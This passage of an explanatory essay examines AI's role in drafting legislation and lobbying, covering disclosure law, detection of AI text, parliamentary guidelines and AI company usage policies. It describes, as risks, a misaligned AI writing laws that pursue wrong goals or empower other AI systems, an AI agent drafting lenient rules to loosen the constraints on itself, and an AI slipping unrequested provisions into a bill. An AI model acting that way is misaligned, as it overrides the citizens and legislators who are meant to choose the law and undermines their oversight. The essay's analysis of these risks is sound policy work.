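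A mistake that a model tends to repeat could affect hundreds of laws, which is also the best reply to the point about human error. The Affordable Care Act's typo affected only one law, though an important one. Models have become much better at legal work, so objections based on obvious blunders will probably keep getting weaker. The remaining errors would be harder to find, and reviewers who had seen many good drafts would have less reason to look for them.

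A vote gives less protection than it seems to if legislators do not understand the text. Many already vote on long bills they have not read in full, and AI could make this problem much worse. According to the essay on Schneier's site, AI is likely to make law more complex because it can write separate provisions for thousands of special cases. That would make it easier to hide what the political scientist Amy McKay calls "microlegislation", loopholes so small that readers may not notice them until they take effect. Legislators should probably use AI to look for such loopholes, preferably a different model from the one that wrote the bill.

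The essay mainly warns that powerful people will use obedient AI to get exactly the law they want, while Nay's main fear is that AI will put things into law that nobody wanted. Disclosure helps with both problems, but more faithful AI would reduce the second and make the first worse, as it would with the letters for Alkermes.

A further danger is that AI could help write the rules for AI. *Superintelligence and Law* gives an example from outside government, the "constitution" that guides Anthropic's Claude models. Its authors include five Anthropic employees and several Claude models, which often supplied first-draft text. This shows how naturally such an arrangement can come about, though it is no sign of a takeover, since Anthropic invited the models to take part. Similarly, a Google model could end up drafting vehicle safety rules at the Department of Transportation that apply to Waymo,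 a driverless taxi firm owned by Google's parent company.

AI could also help legislators find out what people want before anyone drafts a bill. The essay on Schneier's site cites experiments in Kentucky, Massachusetts, France, Scotland, Taiwan and elsewhere in which civic groups use AI to help listen to constituents and develop policy. If these experiments work, statutes could become better evidence of public opinion. But an AI summary of what citizens said can also be biased, and a legislator who reads only the summary would have no way to tell. Publishing the original comments would let other people check the summary.

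## Where could the line between AI help and AI law-making be drawn, and what could hold it?

Nay wanted AI to stop short of making law but, in the lobbying paper, left open where a helpful tool becomes "a key input to the law-making process." Most of the uses that governments are trying fall between a spell-checker, which is clearly a tool, and a system that chooses and enacts a policy, which would clearly be making law.

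The line could depend on who had the idea, who wrote the words, whether an accountable person understood and endorsed the result, or whether the result matches what citizens want. These tests often lead to the same conclusion, but an invented bill shows how they can lead to different ones.

### Four tests on one bill

Suppose a state legislator wants fewer older people to die in heatwaves and asks an AI system for help. The system proposes subsidies for air conditioning, public cooling centres, or a rule that landlords must keep flats below 27°C. The legislator picks the landlord rule and the AI system drafts it. The draft exempts buildings with fewer than five flats, although nobody asked for this. Staff tidy the definitions, halve the fines and keep the exemption, and the bill passes.

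The result of the idea test depends on which idea counts, because the legislator supplied the goal and the AI system supplied the policy. The test draws attention to options that never came up, such as paying neighbours to check on people who live alone. But much ordinary law-making would fail a strict version of it, since legislators have long taken ideas from staff, lobbyists and laws passed elsewhere.

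Under the wording test, AI made the law if it wrote most of the text. This is the easiest test to apply, provided someone keeps the drafts, but it can misclassify bills. A bill would count as AI-made even if the legislator had settled every detail before asking an AI system to put it into legal English, and it would count as human-made if AI had decided everything and an intern had retyped the result.

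Only some parts of the bill pass the endorsement test. The legislator understood the temperature limit and could defend it at an election, and the staff could explain the fines. Nobody could explain the exemption, because nobody noticed that it was a choice. The test therefore works better clause by clause than on a whole bill, but its weakness is that it is hard to observe whether someone understands a clause.

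The public-opinion test depends only on whether voters would want the temperature limit and the exemption, regardless of who wrote them. This has some appeal, but Nay proposes using the law as evidence of what citizens want, and anyone who could already check each clause against citizens' wishes would have much less need of that evidence. A poll might settle the matter for the temperature limit. Hardly anyone will ever poll voters on the exemption, though, and if an AI system estimated their views instead, AI would be judging its own work.

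Endorsement matters most when law is used as information about public values. A statute is evidence of those values because people who answer to voters judged what voters would accept, and it makes little difference who drafted the text. Nobody made that judgment about the exemption for small buildings. An AI system that later studied the statute could not tell this, and might infer that the public cares less about tenants in those buildings.

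Choosing one of three equally likely policies conveys log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information about what the chooser wants. If the draft also settled twenty yes-or-no details that nobody examined, the statute would appear to contain up to 21.6 bits of evidence about human preferences but would actually contain only 1.6, leaving aside the staff's edits. Offering ten equally likely policies would raise the actual figure only to 3.3, while having a person consciously settle the twenty details could add up to 20 bits. Identifying the hidden choices so that people can make them would therefore help more than asking AI for a longer list of policies. A workable answer to Nay's question is that AI becomes a key input when it settles something that no accountable person knew was undecided.

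### The conflict in building legal AI

An early critic of Nay's proposal pointed out that AI has to understand law to learn from it, and that this understanding also makes it better able to shape the law. The fastest way to develop such systems is to sell them for work like contract review. A misaligned system could later use the same skills to write laws that pursue the wrong goal or give more power to other AI systems. The critic acknowledged that it might still be best to expose these problems early and give legal technology companies a stake in solving them.

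Nay accepted the point and replied that research should define where AI is purely a tool that makes human law-makers more efficient and where it does substantive work in making law. Nay also argued that teaching AI the law is mostly a matter of preparing data, such as labelled court opinions, so it speeds up general AI progress less than new model designs or more computing power would. This second reply doesn't really answer the objection, because training on court opinions may make a model much better at drafting a persuasive amendment even if it adds little to the model's general ability.

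Nay now heads Norm Ai, a company that builds legal and regulatory AI, and so has both practical knowledge of where the line might lie and a commercial interest in where it is drawn. That interest is mixed, because a strict rule against AI law-making would exclude some products that such a company could sell to governments.

### Disclosure of AI lobbying

The United States already makes paid lobbyists report some of what they do. In findings printed in the U.S. Code (2021), Congress said that responsible government requires public awareness of lobbyists' efforts, and it blamed the failure of earlier disclosure laws partly on unclear wording. The resulting Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 is in force, and in *Notices and Announcements* (2026) the Clerk of the U.S. House of Representatives reminded lobbyists in July to file their quarterly reports. According to the Act's text on FindLaw, each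 report names the client, the specific issues lobbied on and, as far as practicable, the bill numbers. It also lists the houses of Congress and federal agencies that the lobbyists contacted, and the employees who acted as lobbyists.

None of these items shows whether AI chose the bills or wrote the letters. The list of employees could even mislead, because a firm that replaced nine of its ten lobbyists with an AI system would appear to be lobbying less even if it sent more messages than before. The Act also covers only federal lobbying, so it would not have applied to the email campaign against the South Coast air-quality rules.

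Nay asked how Congress should amend the disclosure laws but proposed no wording. The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Disclosure Improvement Act* (2025), a bill to amend the 1995 Act, concerns exemptions for agents of foreign interests and would not fill this gap.

Disclosure forms would be more useful if they asked lobbyists whether an AI system chose the position and whether a person read each message before it went out. Nearly every lobbyist would soon tick a box marked "AI used", so readers would learn nothing from it. Some firms would lie, and honest answers would not stop the slow drift that Nay fears. But honest answers would help with the open problem of how much weight to give each law as evidence, and so protect some of the law's value as information. For example, an AI system could discount an amendment if disclosures showed that it began with thousands of letters no person had read before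 they were sent.

### Detection and verification

Nay named software that detects AI-written text as a possible remedy, though perhaps a temporary one, and gave the example of DetectGPT, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023. DetectGPT uses the log probability that a language model assigns to a passage, which is roughly a score for how expected the wording is. Small rewordings usually lower the score of an AI-written passage but have a less consistent effect on a human-written one. DetectGPT therefore compares a passage's score with the average score of slightly reworded copies, and a large drop suggests that AI wrote the passage.

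A legislator's office seldom knows which model to test a letter against, and anyone can edit AI text afterwards. Even a good detector would wrongly flag many letters. Suppose AI wrote 2,000 of 20,000 letters, and a detector caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. It would flag 1,800 AI letters and 900 human ones, so a third of the flagged letters would be human-written. Some of the 1,800 would also come from people who used AI to express a view they really held, perhaps in a second language.

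Detecting AI-written text enforces the wording test, but that test is a poor guide to whose judgment a text expresses. Detection works better for exposing a campaign than for judging a single letter. For example, journalists traced thousands of responses on EU tobacco rules to one company's tool. Nay expects an arms race like the one between students and teachers over homework, except that the people trying to influence law may have more resources than the law-makers.

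Verification tries to establish whether a real person sent a message. The simplest method is to write back, as staff did in the South Coast case. This can expose invented senders and stolen names, but few people replied to the staff, which shows that checking afterwards may settle little. Writing back would also have missed most of the Philip Morris campaign, because real customers submitted the text.

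Officials could instead show each sender the full message and count it only after the sender confirmed it. That would have given Philip Morris's customers another chance to notice arguments they had not selected, though many would probably have confirmed without reading. Any identity check would also deter people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee complaining about their employer's safety record.

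### Parliamentary rules and human sign-off

Parliaments have advice on using AI but no common binding rules. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2024), a British body that supports democratic institutions abroad, published what it called the first guidelines for AI in parliaments, with help from more than 20 scholars and practitioners. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments, published its own guidelines in December 2024.

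The IPU's *Risks and challenges for parliaments* advises parliaments to set rules for disclosing AI use in the legislative process, have experts validate AI outputs, and make the whole system auditable. It also urges extreme caution about bringing AI into core legislative systems. Yet the examples the IPU (2024) published alongside the guidelines include AI tools that help draft bills and amendments. The IPU also suggests that parliaments could build an AI drafting assistant together. This would help small legislatures that could not afford their own, but it could spread one system's tendencies through the laws of many countries.

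A parliament can adopt, adapt or ignore this advice. A disclosure rule might have led Rosário to reveal ChatGPT's role in the Porto Alegre ordinance before the vote, but it would do little about a member who quietly broke it. There is no good evidence yet on whether parliaments that follow the guidelines understand their own laws better.

The IPU's first principle is that AI should augment human decisions, not replace them, and the UAE has made a similar promise about its own system. In practice, this usually means a person signs off on each draft. A competent reviewer will catch a contradiction or a policy the government does not want. But staff reviewed the draft of the heat bill and still missed the exemption, because it looked like ordinary legal text.

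Human sign-off would be a stronger safeguard if the drafting system had to list every choice that its instructions left open, and a named person had to explain each one. A different model could check the list for omissions. This process would take time, a serious drawback for the US Department of Transportation and others who are turning to AI mainly to save time. It would also produce a record that later readers could use to tell which provisions had passed without anyone considering them.

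### What AI companies allow

AI companies also decide what their customers may do, and the two described here draw the line in different places. In June 2024, Anthropic prohibited the use of its models for political lobbying to influence legislators or regulators. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) ended this broad ban from that September, after users told the company that it also blocked legitimate policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic still considered AI's influence on democracy a prominent risk, but narrowed the restrictions to deception, disruption of democratic processes, and the targeting of voters and campaigns.

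The latest version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026. It loosened the rules further in one respect by lifting the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting by campaigns, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. It also gathered the rules against deception into a new section. Under the policy, a lobbyist may ask Claude to write to a senator but may not conceal who is paying or invent supporters. It also bars anyone from using Claude to send officials automated messages at scale that hide their artificial origin.

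These rules cover the fakery that critics suspect in several comment campaigns, but not the drift Nay describes, because an honest firm can openly sign a letter whose slant it never chose.

Under Nay's broad definition of law-making, Anthropic's rules have another gap because they protect individual cases more than legislation, which Nay treats as the main source of public values. Anthropic prohibits using Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate or charge. Claude may recommend the outcome of a civil or administrative case, but only if a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation reviews it and the affected person knows that AI was involved. The list of uses that require these controls does not include drafting statutes, even though a statute can bind millions of people. That omission makes sense for rules meant to protect individuals. Anthropic may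 also agree to different restrictions with some government customers.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, still prohibit lobbying. A firm that used an OpenAI model to write and send letters like the ones in Nay's experiment would apparently break the rules. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans fake voter letters and fake comments, and it bans personalised campaign messages even if a person reviews them first. But it defines campaigning and not lobbying, and it allows advocates to use AI for research and other human-directed work, so it is unclear whether a charity may ask ChatGPT for help with a single letter to a legislator. The lobbying ban probably would not stop a legislator like Rosário from using ChatGPT to draft a bill, since drafting one's own bill is not lobbying.

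The evidence on whether company rules work is thin. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests breaking the company's election rules appeared in about 0.002% of conversations, which would be only about five in its sample of 250,000. The figure covers elections, not lobbying, and comes from Anthropic's consumer app, whereas an organised campaign might well build its own tool on the model.

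Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that the company found state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and news sites, although its rules already prohibited this. Such rules let a company cut off abusers it catches, but they do not reliably keep abusers out. They also cannot stop a group from switching to another company's model or running a downloadable one on its own computers.

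### Persons, machines and joint law-making

Most of these safeguards assume that people should remain the law-makers. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale defends that position in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, a 2019 article on the limits of legal automation. If he is right, drafting better laws than people do would not by itself entitle a machine to govern.

Eugene Volokh, another legal scholar, puts more weight on the quality of the result. *Superintelligence and Law* quotes his conclusion that if software regularly beats human judges in opinion-writing competitions, "we should in principle accept it as a judge". The argument is weaker for legislators. A judge mainly has to apply existing law and give good reasons, but a legislator also has to represent voters, which no writing competition can measure.

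In *Superintelligence and Law* (March 2026), Noam Kolt expects AI agents to be subject to law in practice and to use contracts and perhaps courts, while also increasingly producing and enforcing law themselves. Kolt thinks shaping legal institutions may in the longer run be "a joint human-AI endeavor". Kolt is forecasting this more than recommending it, and wants research on how to protect human agency as it happens.

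Kolt argues that these changes would unsettle any theory that bases the legitimacy of legal institutions on their human origins. Some of the damage would occur whether or not legitimacy depends on human origins. AI agents could change rules faster than people could learn them, justify decisions with reasoning that nobody could follow, or demand precautions that no human could take. They could also adapt rules in real time, so that the rules were no longer general or public. Kolt says such rules would be arbitrary power rather than law. Even an AI system that identified exactly what the public wanted would therefore have to make law slowly and plainly enough for people to follow it.

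A related danger is that AI agents that detected and punished every minor offence could make civil disobedience impossible, and could penalise people for resisting a law before their challenge reached a court. This matters for Nay's argument too, because widespread disobedience is one way legislators learn that a law has lost public support. If fear of punishment stopped people from disobeying, legislators might think an unpopular law was popular.

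Kolt calls the result "dizzyingly circular" for alignment, because AI agents would partly write the law meant to steer them. An agent that helps write the rules it must follow has an incentive to loosen them. Kolt's example is an agent that drafts lenient cryptocurrency rules so that AI agents can trade online more freely. Even perfect compliance with such rules would show very little about whether the agent was safe.

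Some scholars would accept AI agents as full legal actors with rights and duties. They argue that this would encourage useful trade and make people safer. Kolt worries that it could backfire, because legal recognition helped corporations gain enough power to shape the law for their own ends. If AI agents openly become partners in law-making, recording which provisions people chose and which an AI system supplied will matter even more. Without that record, an AI system trying to learn human values from the law could not distinguish those values from its own.
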